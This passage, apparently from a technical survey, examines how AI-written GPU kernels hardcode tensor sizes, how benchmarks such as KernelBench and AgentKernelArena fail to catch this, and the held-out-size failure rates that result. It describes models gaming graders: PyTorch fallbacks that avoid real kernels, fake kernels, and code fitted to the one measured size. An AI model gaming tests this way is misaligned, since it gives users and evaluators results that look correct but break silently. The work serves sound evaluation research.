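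None of the checks in the table penalises a hardcoded dimension. A kernel with one runs on the GPU, does its work there and returns a real result, so it passes every test for fake kernels. A GPT-5 judge can flag unfamiliar kinds of cheating and might flag a hardcoded dimension, but none of the six categories that Tehrani and colleagues define covers it. More random inputs don't help either. Li and colleagues found KernelBench's five inputs insufficient and used 1,000, but they don't describe varying the size. None of the five evaluations, as their developers describe them, runs the same kernel at a second size. Baronio and colleagues acknowledge one consequence, that their speedups are accurate only for the preset tensor sizes on their H200 GPUs.

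Some checks even make a safe kernel harder to write. The simplest way to protect a kernel that works only at 4,096 is to call PyTorch at every other size:

```python
if x.shape[-1] != 4096:
    return torch.nn.functional.relu(x)   # general code for other sizes
return fast_relu_4096(x)
```

Kevin's check gives this code zero reward because it contains a forbidden PyTorch call, even though that line never runs at the measured size. CUDA Agent's instructions also forbid such calls. These rules exist because models used fallbacks to avoid writing kernels at all. A model can still write the general version as a second kernel, but that takes more code, adds chances for error and earns no extra reward.

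### Different sizes for different problems

Tehrani and colleagues collected PyTorch programs from public repositories and asked a language model to propose realistic dimensions for each. Removing programs that failed to run left 11,363 problems, from which they drew training sets of 100 and 1,000. Training therefore covers many sizes, but the grader they describe has no step that runs the same kernel at more than one size.

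Suppose three problems ask for row sums, with rows of 4,096, 3,000 and 1,001 numbers. A model that always writes `j < 4096` gets the second and third problems wrong, so training discourages that. But a model that copies the length from each prompt writes `j < 4096`, then `j < 3000`, then `j < 1001`, and gets full reward on all three, although each kernel works for only one length. Varying sizes between problems teaches a model to use the right length for each problem, which it can do by copying the number into the code. Distinguishing a copied length from one read at run time requires running the same kernel at a second size.

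Varied sizes still have some value. If some of them, such as 1,001, are not multiples of the kernel's block size, a model that always omits tail masks will lose reward on those problems.

A newer system, described in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026), may come closer to testing one kernel at several sizes. It runs each kernel on at least five test cases. A kernel that compiles but fails every case gets −2, one that fails half gets −1, and only a kernel that passes all of them earns anything for speed. If the cases differed in size, a kernel with a constant loop bound would usually fail at least one and lose the speed reward. The dataset has "diverse input configurations", but Mahmud and colleagues don't specify whether tensor sizes vary when they describe the test procedure. The prompt also contains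 the test inputs, so it would give the model any such sizes in advance.

### Hardcoded dimensions in a trained model's kernels

CUDA Agent provides direct examples of hardcoded dimensions from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues trained Seed1.6, a ByteDance model, on 6,000 synthetic tasks, after removing any that closely resembled KernelBench's. They then print the model's solutions to three KernelBench tasks. One task turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a diagonal matrix and multiplies it by a 4096 × 4096 matrix. The core of the kernel is:

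```cuda
int total_elements = 4096 * 4096;
while (idx < total_elements) {
    int row = idx / 4096;
    output[idx] = A[row] * B[idx];
    idx += gridDim.x * 128;
}
```

The function that launches this kernel receives the three arrays but not their sizes. With an 8192 × 8192 matrix, the loop would stop after a quarter of the elements. It would also divide by the wrong row length, so only the first 4,096 of 67 million results would use the correct number from the list. The solution to the second task also hardcodes its sizes, 8192 and 1024, in its loops and launch code. Dai and colleagues omit the code that connects the kernels to Python, which could contain a check that rejects other sizes.

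The third solution includes a kernel that adds two tensors and applies ReLU. It takes the number of elements as an argument, reads four numbers at a time and handles any leftovers separately, so it works at any length. The same trained model therefore writes both general and size-specific kernels. Its instructions encourage general ones, with a template that takes the size from the input tensor and a checklist that includes comparing each thread's index with the size.

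The first two kernels are 73 and 24 times as fast as torch.compile, but Dai and colleagues attribute most of the speedup to algebra. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only scales each row, so the kernel needs one multiplication per element instead of a full matrix product. Li and colleagues report a 64-fold speedup for CUDA-L1 on the same task, from the same simplification. A general kernel that used this algebra would almost certainly beat both baselines by more than 5% and reach CUDA Agent's maximum reward of 3, so hardcoding the sizes would not have increased the reward on a task like this. The model may have learned to hardcode sizes on training tasks where it did help, or it may have done so before training and the reward never discouraged it.

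### Constants that come from habit

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) found that frozen models also rely on stock numbers. The study tested gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder-Next and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on KernelBench tasks at their original sizes and at much smaller ones. In one task, the matrix dimensions shrank from 2048, 8192 and 4096 to 128, 512 and 256. The models could revise their kernels after feedback.

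The language models' kernels performed much worse at the unusual sizes. Stating the size in the prompt made no measurable difference, because the models used much the same kernel parameters whatever size the prompt specified. A conventional tuning program, which measures many variants of a kernel, beat the models on roughly 70% of kernels at the less common sizes. Redko and colleagues conclude that the models depend more on what they learned before the task than on feedback during it.

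This habit differs from hardcoding a benchmark's tensor size. Kernel parameters are usually choices such as the number of threads in a block or the size of a tile, and with a proper mask, a poor choice usually only makes the kernel slower. The models in this study also adapted their code too little to the requested size, whereas a model that hardcodes 131072 from the prompt fits its code too closely to that size. The study therefore shows that a fixed number in a kernel need not come from a reward for speed at that size, but it doesn't show how often frozen models hardcode tensor dimensions.

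Reward can also build on habit, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen code that a model already writes at least occasionally. If a model hardcodes dimensions in some of its kernels before training, a reward measured at one size will strengthen the habit where it makes kernels faster and have little effect on it elsewhere. Frozen models have also been through earlier training by reward. Baronio and colleagues note that QwQ-32B, the model they started from, had already gone through heavy post-training. A habit in a frozen model may therefore come from human-written code, from rewards on other programming tasks, or from both.

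None of these papers compares how often a model hardcodes dimensions before and after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues measured cheating during training, which shows that such a comparison is possible, but they counted kernels that did no real work rather than kernels that failed at other sizes. Dai and colleagues show the trained model's kernels but not Seed1.6's attempts at the same tasks before training, so we can't tell whether training led the model to hardcode 4096.

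## When is it legitimate to build a kernel for one size?

Skilled CUDA programmers also write tensor sizes into their kernels, because a compiler can often produce faster code when it has them. Whether that is sound engineering depends on the sizes the kernel has to handle. A kernel for one layer of one language model may only need to handle one row length, while a replacement for PyTorch's softmax has to work for any row length. KernelBench's task files don't specify which kind of kernel is required, so people can disagree about whether a kernel that works at only one size solves the task.

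### The case for building in a size

Zhang and colleagues made KernelBench-Verified to catch kernels that exploit the values in KernelBench's tests. In their extra tests, they multiply the usual inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1 but deliberately keep every tensor the same size. They consider constant loop bounds, fixed buffers and wide loads legitimate ways to use a known size, and think testing at other sizes would measure robustness to a change of size instead of the quality of the optimisation.

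Their example is a KernelBench task that starts with a convolution producing 64 channels. The remaining steps normalise the channels, apply two activation functions, add the convolution's output back in and combine the channels into one number per position. GPT-5.5 fused these later steps into a kernel in which a single thread loops over all the channels. In outline:

```cuda
#pragma unroll
for (int c = 0; c < 64; ++c) {
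    if (c >= C) break;      // C is the real number of channels
    /* normalise, activate, add, accumulate */
}
```

As in Kevin's convolution kernel, the constant lets the compiler unroll the loop, and here unrolling lets the GPU overlap the work on different channels. The constant also lets the compiler keep the intermediate values in registers, each thread's small, very fast storage. If the compiler doesn't know the loop bound, it may have to put some of those values in much slower memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

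It is unclear how much of that speedup comes from the constant. PyTorch runs the steps one after another and writes each intermediate result to global memory, while this kernel makes a single pass over the channels. A loop that reads its bound at run time could make the same single pass, but Zhang and colleagues don't report timing such a loop.

Another reason to specialise is that kernels are becoming easier to write. General libraries make sense when expert time is scarce, because one kernel can serve many users. Li, Khudia and Jin, in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, ask why models with a billion and a trillion parameters should share a kernel if software can write one for each. Their system at Databricks, an agent loop called Proteus, wrote kernels for parts of the Qwen 3.5 122B language model that were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones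 available in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. A company can use such kernels for as long as it serves that model, because the model's own dimensions don't change.

### Two kernels that the judges rejected

After their extra tests, Zhang and colleagues audited the 453 surviving kernels that still beat PyTorch. All came from frozen models answering a single prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each judged every kernel, given its reference code and its measured gains in speed and memory. Both were instructed to consider whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, including sizes outside the test.

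Neither judge flagged 405 of the kernels. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly over edge cases such as inputs that are not valid numbers, and Claude alone flagged 8, over faulty algebra. Both flagged the remaining six, which Zhang and colleagues then reviewed by hand. They counted four as exploits of other kinds and reclassified two as legitimate uses of a known size. GPT-5.5 had written the two reclassified kernels that it later flagged as a judge.

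One of them is the 64-channel kernel. Because of its `break`, it works with fewer than 64 channels, but with 128 it silently ignores half of them. The other kernel belongs to a vision transformer, a network that applies attention to images. The task sets the length of the network's internal vectors to 128, and the kernel's loops stop there:

```cuda
for (int j = 0; j < 128; ++j) {
    if (j < E) { /* add one product to the sum */ }
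}
```

The reference class has a default length of 512, so anyone who creates the network without giving a length gets E = 512. The kernel then adds up only the first 128 of the 512 products in each sum and raises no error. At the benchmark's size, it is correct and 1.7 times as fast as PyTorch.

Zhang and colleagues defend both kernels as correct for the stated problem and as something a human CUDA engineer would write, and they consider the judges' standard stricter than the benchmark requires. Their defence fits KernelBench's aim of producing specialised kernels. It also seems unfair to call a kernel a cheat for using the only size in its prompt. But the judges were asking whether the kernel computes what the reference class computes, and they were right that it doesn't when the class accepts other sizes.

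The audit doesn't establish how many of the 453 kernels hardcode a dimension. The judges read the code without running it at other sizes, and Zhang and colleagues individually reviewed only the kernels that both judges had flagged.

### The case against

The author of a library kernel can't know the input size in advance, because the caller chooses it. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents write kernels for NVIDIA GPUs. The agents first tune a kernel at one size, then adapt it for library use in a separate stage with its own goals and tests.

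BackendBench, from Meta's PyTorch team, tests generated replacements for 271 PyTorch operators against PyTorch's own test suites, because the aim is to add the kernels to PyTorch itself (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026, *SOL-ExecBench*). A library kernel has to work at many sizes, so a softmax that handles only rows of 4,096 would be useless there, however fast it was.

PyTorch's code has to work at every size, so a kernel built for one size may get part of its speedup from leaving out cases that users need. Calling that kernel "faster than PyTorch" can wrongly suggest that it could replace PyTorch's code. In *KernelArc*, Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent eight hours to speed up the multiplication of 4096 × 4096 matrices. Its kernel reached 766 trillion operations per second, against 742 for NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, but they state that this doesn't show a generally faster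 kernel.

A specialised kernel may end up running at other sizes even if nobody planned it, because people reuse code, often without knowing its assumptions. In the vision transformer, leaving out one optional argument produces wrong answers. Li and colleagues at Databricks, who favour specialised kernels, describe their fastest kernel for one step of Qwen as safe for a particular batch size and layout, not as a universal replacement.

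### Model dimensions and token counts

In a program that serves language models, some tensor dimensions are fixed by the model, such as the length of its internal vectors. Others, such as the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) in each step, change with the number of users and the length of their prompts. Production kernels often hardcode the fixed dimensions and read the others at run time.

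*MonoMoE* (Gong, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon kernel of this type for mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The kernel fixes the number of experts, the length of the token vectors, the internal width of each expert and the maximum number of tokens when it compiles. It reads the actual number of tokens and the number of experts per token when it runs. Fixing the model's dimensions lets the compiler work out loop bounds and memory layouts exactly, which is the advantage that Zhang and colleagues want to protect.

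Amazon's engineers list their models' dimensions in a table, and a generator produces a kernel for each entry, so they don't have to write each one by hand. The serving program then picks the right kernel for the model. To support another compatible model, they add an entry and run the generator again. The kernels are up to 1.54 times as fast as vLLM's existing code for the same layer.

The 64-channel kernel could use the same approach. If the bound were a template parameter, a number that the compiler fills in separately for each version, the launch code could choose between versions:

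```cuda
if (C <= 64)       fused<64> <<<grid, block>>>(x, out, C);
else if (C <= 128) fused<128><<<grid, block>>>(x, out, C);
else               general   <<<grid, block>>>(x, out, C);
```

Each `fused` version has a constant loop bound, so the compiler can unroll the loop, and `general` handles everything larger. At 64 channels, this code should run about as fast as the original, but there is more of it to write and test.

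A program can also be tuned for particular token counts and still work at others. One of Kundu and colleagues' tasks multiplies the output of an attention layer by a weight matrix, and the benchmark scores it at 16 sizes. Their agents built a table of cuBLAS settings for particular token counts. If the table has no usable entry for a count, the code lets cuBLAS choose the setting. The program may therefore run more slowly at an unexpected token count, but the result should still be correct. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that its final kernels also chose between code paths by size. The search kept a code path only if it improved performance over the measured workload and kept the results correct.

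### How three benchmarks specify sizes

Three newer benchmarks take their tensor sizes from real models and test each kernel at several of those sizes. Models with frozen weights, running in agent loops, wrote the kernels in the benchmarks' published results.

Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *FlashInfer-Bench*, ran three language models on a set of user prompts and recorded the operations they performed. Every task labels each dimension as either constant or variable. This is the label for a matrix multiplication from the Qwen3-30B-A3B model:

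```json
"axes": {
  "M": { "type": "var" },
  "N": { "type": "const", "value": 128 },
  "K": { "type": "const", "value": 2048 }
}
```

A kernel for this task may hardcode 128 and 2048 but has to read M, which is 6 in one of the recorded workloads. A multiplication with a different N or K is a separate task. Xing and colleagues prefer to define tasks this narrowly because it allows more optimisation and makes it clear which kernel to use. The dataset has 41 task definitions and 1,600 workloads, an average of 39 per definition.

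The agent starts with the definition, the programming language and the GPU type. This information includes the constant dimensions and the fact that M varies, but not the test values for M. After each attempt, the agent receives an evaluation record whose format includes the workload's dimensions, so the feedback can reveal them. Xing and colleagues say their public leaderboard uses hidden workloads.

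GPT-5 followed these labels in one Triton kernel it wrote. The task fixes N and K at 4096, and the code raises an error if either has another value. It accepts any M and masks the rows past the end. The kernel was correct on every workload tested, though only about a fifth as fast as PyTorch.

SOL-ExecBench uses an extended version of the same format for 235 problems from 124 models. The models' constants are part of the code, while batch sizes typically range from 1 to 64 and sequence lengths from 128 to 8,192. Most problems have 16 workloads, and *SOLAR* (2026) puts the total at 3,957. Lin and colleagues publish the dataset, so an agent or its developers can look up the test sizes before writing any code. KernelArc's table of token counts shows how an agent can use a known list of sizes and still support others.

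*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) takes its tensor sizes from Alibaba's inference clusters, which have more than 10,000 accelerators. Its benchmark, Atrex-Bench, covers 30 operators at 440 sizes in total. It keeps the models' dimensions exact and groups similar token counts, from a single token up to long prompts. Each operator has between 3 and 56 sizes, which can come from different models, so a kernel may have to support more than one value of a dimension that is fixed within each model. The agent can read the full list of sizes in `shapes.json`, but the benchmark hides each operator's origin and the hardware limits used in scoring.

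| Benchmark | Fixed for each task | Varies between tests | Sizes available to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | All dimensions | Only the values | The one test size |
| FlashInfer-Bench | Model dimensions | Dimensions set by traffic, such as token count | Model dimensions at the start, others possibly through feedback |
| SOL-ExecBench | Model dimensions | Mainly batch size and sequence length | All, in the public dataset |
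| Atrex-Bench | The list of sizes | Token counts and, for some operators, model dimensions | All, in `shapes.json` |

A benchmark can list many sizes without its score requiring a kernel to work at all of them. Atrex-Bench measures how close a kernel comes to the hardware's limit at each size, and its main performance score is the median over the sizes where the kernel is correct. Suppose an operator has three sizes. A kernel that is correct at all three and reaches 20%, 30% and 40% of the limit scores 0.3, while a kernel that reaches 40% at one size and is wrong at the other two scores 0.4. The second kernel scores higher even though the share of correct sizes, which the benchmark also reports, would be 33% for it and 100% for the first.

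### A test based on the declared domain

The declared domain is the set of sizes on which a task says the kernel must work. It gives a practical way to judge a kernel with a hardcoded dimension:

1. Does the kernel give correct results at every size in the declared domain?
2. At any other size, does a guard detect the problem before the kernel runs and send the input to general code that works?

A kernel that fails the first question is wrong, however fast it is at the measured size. The second question matters most for a kernel meant to replace a general operator. If the kernel serves only one model, a guard that stops with a clear error may be enough, because no correct use of the model would trigger it.

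| Kernel | Where it works | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's matrix multiplication | N = K = 4096, any M | Raises an error |
| KernelArc's attention projection | Any token count, with tuned settings for some | Uses the library's own setting for counts without a usable entry |
| GPT-5.5's 64-channel kernel | Up to 64 channels | Returns wrong numbers |
| GPT-5.5's vision transformer | Vectors of up to 128 numbers | Returns wrong numbers |

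The first two kernels suit their tasks. Whether the other two are correct depends on which sizes they must handle, which KernelBench's task files don't declare. Both are correct if they must handle only the test size, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but both fail if they must handle every size that the reference class accepts. Either way, a guard would have made them safer with almost no overhead. Hardcoding 64 channels plausibly makes a kernel faster, but silently ignoring a 65th channel adds no further speed.

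A guard should check only the conditions the kernel requires, which may be looser than an exact match to the measured size. The 64-channel kernel requires `C <= 64`, so a guard that accepted only 64 would reject inputs the kernel can handle. *DLCB* (2026) describes a compiler that applies this idea to wide loads. Its generated code checks at run time whether the last dimension is a multiple of the load width and whether its elements are adjacent in memory. If either check fails, the code handles the elements one at a time. Rows of 1,000 and 4,096 numbers can therefore both use wide loads, while a row of 1,001 runs more slowly instead of crashing.

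Choosing a kernel at run time can add little delay. Xing and colleagues built a function that looks up the fastest tested kernel for an input's size, with the original operator as the fallback. The function adds 1 to 2 microseconds per call. When they used it for one operation in a running language model, total response time rose by less than 0.8%.

It also matters when developers declare the domain. If they can do so after tuning, they can shrink it to whatever their kernel supports, and every kernel passes. Ye and colleagues therefore declare the domain first. Their dispatch rules may divide it into parts but can't add convenient new sizes to the evaluation. Ye and colleagues also test the boundaries between the parts, any gaps or overlaps in the guards, and the fallback. For two nearest-neighbour tasks and k-means clustering, the finished sets of kernels ran at 112, 198 and 124 sizes.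 They returned no incorrect outputs and were on average between 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast as the references.

Fallbacks create a problem for benchmarks because a model can leave all the work to them. In Atrex-Bench, Qwen3.7-Max got 84.8% of its results right, but its code spent only 43.8% of its GPU time in kernels written in the requested language. Kevin and CUDA Agent address this problem by banning PyTorch calls, but that also rules out the simplest safe fallback. *Kernel Forge* (2026) describes a system that generates and deploys CUDA kernels. The system uses a generated kernel only where it is valid, fits the recorded pattern of calls and runs faster than PyTorch, and it records whether each path runs generated code, a library wrapper or a PyTorch fallback. A benchmark that kept such a record could allow fallbacks outside the declared domain and still credit speed only where the model's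 own kernel ran.

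## How often do kernels fail at sizes they were not built for?

Few researchers have tested model-written kernels at held-out sizes, which are hidden from the model and left out of its score. In the largest such test, AMD's AgentKernelArena, kernels nearly always kept working at these sizes when an agent had edited existing code, but failed more often when the agent had written them from scratch. Frozen models running in agent loops wrote all the kernels in that test.

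### Kernels that stay correct but slow down

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents robust-kbench, a benchmark from the company Sakana AI. Its 12 tasks come from a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the image network ResNet, and transformers such as Llama. Eight tasks compute a layer's output, and four compute the gradients used in training.

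Each task can have several configurations. For the gradient of a linear layer, the basic configuration has a batch size of 64, with 128 inputs and 10 outputs. A second has a batch size of 4, with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. A kernel counts as correct only if it matches PyTorch in all configurations, but its speed is measured in just one.

Four frozen models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposed kernels over ten rounds. Their prompts contained up to five earlier correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest. The search therefore favored kernels that were correct at several sizes and fast at one size.

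Lange and colleagues then timed some of the finished kernels at new sizes. Kernels for layer normalisation (LayerNorm) and for a linear layer followed by ReLU lost speed, while kernels for a ResNet block kept their advantage. They show the results in a chart and give no figure for the loss in the text. At the original size, the linear-ReLU kernel was 2.65 times as fast as PyTorch and the ResNet kernel 2.49 times. The LayerNorm kernel, at that same size, was 12.5 times as fast as one of two PyTorch baselines but less than a fifth as fast as the other.

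The linear-ReLU kernel reads every dimension at run time rather than hardcoding it. It assigns each output number to a group of 32 threads, which multiply one row of inputs by one row of weights. This suits a small layer, but in a large one many groups load the same rows repeatedly, whereas a tiled kernel would reuse them. A kernel can therefore be fitted to one size by its design alone, and searching the code for suspicious constants would not reveal it.

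### Faults that the correctness tests missed

Two of the kernels that Lange and colleagues print passed the correctness tests but would still fail at other sizes. One combines a convolution, ReLU and pooling, and was 3.4 times as fast as PyTorch. It chooses between two compiled versions according to the width of the convolution's filter. In outline:

```cuda
if (K == 3) conv_kernel<3><<<blocks, threads>>>(/* ... */);
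else        conv_kernel<5><<<blocks, threads>>>(/* ... */);  // "fallback"
```

The second version works only for filters of width 5, although a comment calls it the fallback. With a filter of width 7, it would read the wrong weights and compute the wrong output dimensions. The kernel for cross-entropy, a loss function for classifiers, avoids this problem because it has fast versions for 10 and 100 classes and a fallback that reads the number of classes when it runs.

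The LayerNorm kernel would crash on a matrix with several rows of 1,001 numbers, even though it has an extra loop for row lengths that aren't multiples of four. It loads four numbers at a time but never checks that each row starts at an aligned address. The tests presumably included no such matrix, since the kernel passed them.

Lange and colleagues also ran their search on KernelBench. They print a kernel for the same diagonal-matrix task that CUDA Agent solved with 4096 written into its loops. Theirs reads both dimensions from the tensors, but it handles the end of each row incorrectly:

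```cuda
bool ok = (row < N) & (c < M);
C[row * M + c] = ok ? a * b : 0;     // should not write at all if !ok
```

Each block covers 128 columns. If the matrix has 1,000 columns, eight blocks cover 1,024, and the last 24 positions lie past the end of the row. The kernel writes zeros there, but in memory those positions are the first 24 results of the next row. A zero replaces a correct result if the thread writing the zero writes last. This can't happen at 4,096 columns, because 4,096 is a multiple of 128. The kernel passed KernelBench's check with a 51x speedup, which Lange and colleagues attribute to an inefficient reference implementation.

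These examples confirm that search with frozen models produces such faults, but a few printed kernels can't show how common they are.

### How AgentKernelArena tests held-out sizes

Younesian and colleagues gave coding agents 196 tasks on an AMD MI300X GPU in April 2026. In 24 tasks, the agent had to speed up a kernel written in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. In another 148, it had to speed up a Triton kernel, and most of these kernels came from vLLM. The remaining 24 used the same operators as the HIP tasks, but the agent got only a PyTorch module and had to write the HIP kernel from scratch.

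They tested eight combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Cursor Agent and Codex. The agents could compile, test and profile their code, had up to an hour per task, and were asked to produce up to three successive versions. Each combination attempted every task three times.

Unlike KernelBench, the arena measures each kernel at several sizes, and the agent can see all of them. In a July 2026 walk-through, Younesian and colleagues show the five sizes for one normalisation task: 32 × 128, 64 × 512, 128 × 1024, 256 × 2048 and 512 × 4096. Every dimension is a power of two, so a kernel without a tail mask could pass at all five.

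To create the held-out sizes, Claude Opus 4.6 read each task's kernel and tests, then wrote eight new configurations. They fall into six categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Boundary cases | A batch of 1, or a dimension equal to the block size |
| Larger | The main dimension at least two to four times as long |
| Smaller | The main dimension at least two to four times shorter |
| Awkward alignment | 37, 131 or 4003 |
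| Lopsided | 1 × 65536 |
| Realistic | Sizes from real transformer workloads |

AMD publishes the script that generates the configurations but keeps the configurations themselves private, so that future agents can't prepare for them.

After the agent finishes, the evaluation runs both its code and the original code at the held-out sizes. Each task then has one of four outcomes:

| | Agent's code passes | Agent's code fails |
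|---|---|---|
| **Original passes** | Both pass | Regression |
| **Original fails** | Improvement | Both fail |

The main measure is conditional correctness, the share of tasks where the agent's code passes among those where the original passes:

$$P(\text{agent's code correct}\mid\text{original correct}) = \frac{N_{\text{both pass}}}{N_{\text{both pass}} + N_{\text{regression}}}$$

Suppose that out of 24 tasks, both versions pass on 18, only the original passes on 2, only the agent's version passes on 1, and both fail on 3. Conditional correctness counts only the 20 tasks where the original passes, so it is 18/20, or 90%. This avoids penalizing an agent for sizes that the original never supported. The tasks don't declare which sizes a kernel must handle, so the metric in effect uses the sizes where the original works.

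A task fails the arena's standard correctness check if its kernel is wrong at any of the eight held-out configurations. The failure rate per task can therefore be much higher than the rate per size. If each size had an independent 6% chance of failure, about 39% of tasks would fail. Real failures aren't independent, because a kernel with room for 32 rows fails at every larger number of rows.

For tasks where both versions pass, Younesian and colleagues also compute a generalisation gap from the average speedups $\bar{s}$ at the measured and held-out sizes:

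$$\Delta_g = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{measured}} - \bar{s}_{\text{held-out}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{measured}}}$$

If the average speedup falls from 4 to 3, the gap is 0.25. A negative gap means the speedup is larger at the held-out sizes.

### How often the agents' kernels failed

The ranges below run from the worst to the best of the eight combinations, after averaging each one's three runs.

| Task | Agent starts from | Correct at measured sizes | Conditional correctness at held-out sizes |
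|---|---|---|---|
| HIP-to-HIP | A HIP kernel | 95.8–100% | 93.6–100% |
| Triton-to-Triton | A Triton kernel | 97.7–100% | 90.9–99.4% |
| PyTorch-to-HIP | A PyTorch module | 69.4–100% | 59.7–90.3% |

Most of the drop in correctness that Younesian and colleagues attribute to hardcoded sizes is probably unrelated to size. They conclude that agents writing kernels from scratch often hardcode assumptions about size, and that this lowers correctness by up to 40%.

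The lowest figure, 59.7%, comes from Cursor Agent with GPT-5.4 and corresponds to 43 of 72 attempts (three runs of 24 tasks). Only 50 of the 72 kernels compiled. The other 22 failed mainly because the code that connects the kernel to Python was missing or malformed. The appendix counts 8 to 11 regressions per run and divides by all 24 tasks, so it appears to count kernels that never compiled as regressions. All 50 kernels that compiled were correct at the measured sizes. If 43 of them also passed at the held-out sizes, only seven, or 14%, failed because the size changed.

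At the top of the range, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 72 kernels that were all correct at the measured sizes. At the held-out sizes, 65 of them (90.3%) remained correct and seven failed.

Younesian and colleagues note that combinations with more compilation failures also do worse at held-out sizes, and suggest that the same models are prone to both mistakes. But counting kernels that never compiled as regressions would produce much of that pattern by itself. Some of the six combinations in between may still have lost more than 14% of their working kernels. Most of the six had few compilation failures, so a low score for one of those would mostly reflect failures at new sizes.

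The appendix gives a slightly wider range for kernels written from scratch, from 54% to 92%. It seems to quote single runs instead of averages, since 13 out of 24 is 54% and 22 out of 24 is 92%. With only 24 tasks, one kernel changes a run's result by about four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

These rates also depend on which held-out sizes were chosen. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Cursor Agent, wrote the sizes and was also one of the models tested, so it may have overlooked the same cases in both roles. According to the appendix, this combination had the best results on kernels written from scratch, but its lead was at most a task or two per run, which could easily be chance. A different model or a person might have chosen sizes that revealed more or fewer faults.

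Speed held up better than correctness. On the HIP-to-HIP tasks, several combinations had speedups up to 23% larger at the held-out sizes. On the Triton tasks, the average speedup changed by less than 10% for every combination. The kernels written from scratch that still worked were also relatively faster at the new sizes.

These averages leave out kernels that failed, even fast ones. They also compare each kernel with the original code at the same size, so a speedup can grow because the original slows down more than the kernel does. The results therefore don't contradict the slowdowns in robust-kbench, where the search timed kernels at only one size.

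### What went wrong in individual kernels

Younesian and colleagues describe four kernels that worked at the measured sizes and failed at a held-out one.

| Kernel | Agent and model | What happened at the new size |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, from scratch | Cursor Agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | Error: 64 rows exceed `MAX_ROWS` of 32 |
| Distillation loss, HIP-to-HIP | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | Error: 37 channels exceed `MAX_C` of 32 |
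| Token counts per expert, Triton | Cursor Agent, Composer 2 | Error: a dimension must be a power of two |
| Recurrent kernel, Triton | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | Wrong numbers, off by up to 4.70 |

The first two agents chose fixed amounts of shared memory based on the measured sizes. Their kernels had speedups of 9.6 and 28.9, and both had a guard that raised an error for larger inputs but no general code to fall back on. The row limit is harder to defend than the channel limit, because the number of rows usually varies in practice, while a program may always use the same number of channels.

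The third kernel counts how many tokens go to each expert in a mixture-of-experts layer. The agent used Triton's histogram function, which requires the number of bins to be a power of two. All the measured sizes met that condition, but one held-out number of experts didn't.

Only the recurrent kernel returned wrong numbers without raising an error. Younesian and colleagues say the way it divides work into tiles accumulates numerical error at other sequence lengths. An error of 4.70 seems too large for rounding alone, so the kernel may also mishandle part of the sequence.

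Three of the four failures therefore raised an error. But these are selected examples, and Younesian and colleagues don't say how many regressions raised an error and how many returned wrong numbers. A conditional correctness of 90% could mean that one kernel in ten raises an error on some inputs, or that one in ten silently returns wrong numbers.

### Why editing is safer than writing from scratch

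The HIP-to-HIP and PyTorch-to-HIP tasks cover the same 24 operators, so differences in operator difficulty can't explain the gap in their results. An agent that edits a HIP kernel starts with code that already reads dimensions, computes a grid and handles leftover elements. It can change the block size or add wide loads and leave most of the rest alone. An agent that starts from a PyTorch module has code that works at many sizes but no GPU code to copy, so it has to choose the buffers, loop bounds and thread layout itself. It can easily take the numbers for these from the test sizes.

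Younesian and colleagues think Triton's block-based design steers agents toward changes that work at any size, so Triton itself may provide some protection. The agent that added `MAX_C` was editing a HIP kernel, so editing an existing kernel does not guarantee that the result will work at other sizes.

The scoring may also make editing look safer than it is. Conditional correctness excludes a task if the original fails at even one of the eight held-out configurations. A language model drafted the starting HIP kernels and people then reviewed them, so some may have had size limits too. If the agent's edit adds another limit to such a kernel, the result is "both fail" and doesn't count against the agent. This should happen less often in comparisons with PyTorch's own code, which handles a much wider range of sizes.

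### Kernels written for varying sizes from the start

*AKG Kernel Agent* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Huawei and Hunan University that uses a frozen DeepSeek-V3.1 to write kernels. The paper's benchmark has 214 operators with fixed sizes and 198 with sizes that vary over realistic ranges. The system makes four attempts per operator and succeeds if at least one passes.

On an NVIDIA A100, it succeeded on 90.9% of operators with varying sizes and 87.4% of those with fixed sizes. On Huawei's Ascend 910B, the figures were 85.4% and 82.2%. It would be surprising if varying sizes were easier, and the difference seems to come from the choice of operators. The fixed set includes 22 matrix multiplications, for example, and the varying set only 11. Four categories have the same number of operators in both sets, and their A100 percentages correspond to these counts:

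| Category | Operators | Solved with varying sizes | Solved with fixed sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 27 | 25 | 22 |
| Tensor manipulation | 26 | 23 | 26 |
| Indexing | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Fused operations | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 67 | 57 | 58 |

For these operators, supporting varying sizes made almost no difference to the success rate. Du and colleagues measured how often the system could write a kernel for varying sizes when that was the task. They don't report running the fixed-size kernels at new sizes, so their figures can't be compared with AgentKernelArena's conditional correctness.

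Their correctness check can also miss the kind of fault that new sizes tend to reveal. With 32-bit numbers, it allows up to 0.1% of a kernel's results to be wrong by any amount. A kernel that processes 1,001 numbers in groups of four and skips the one left over gets 0.0999% of its results wrong, so it passes.

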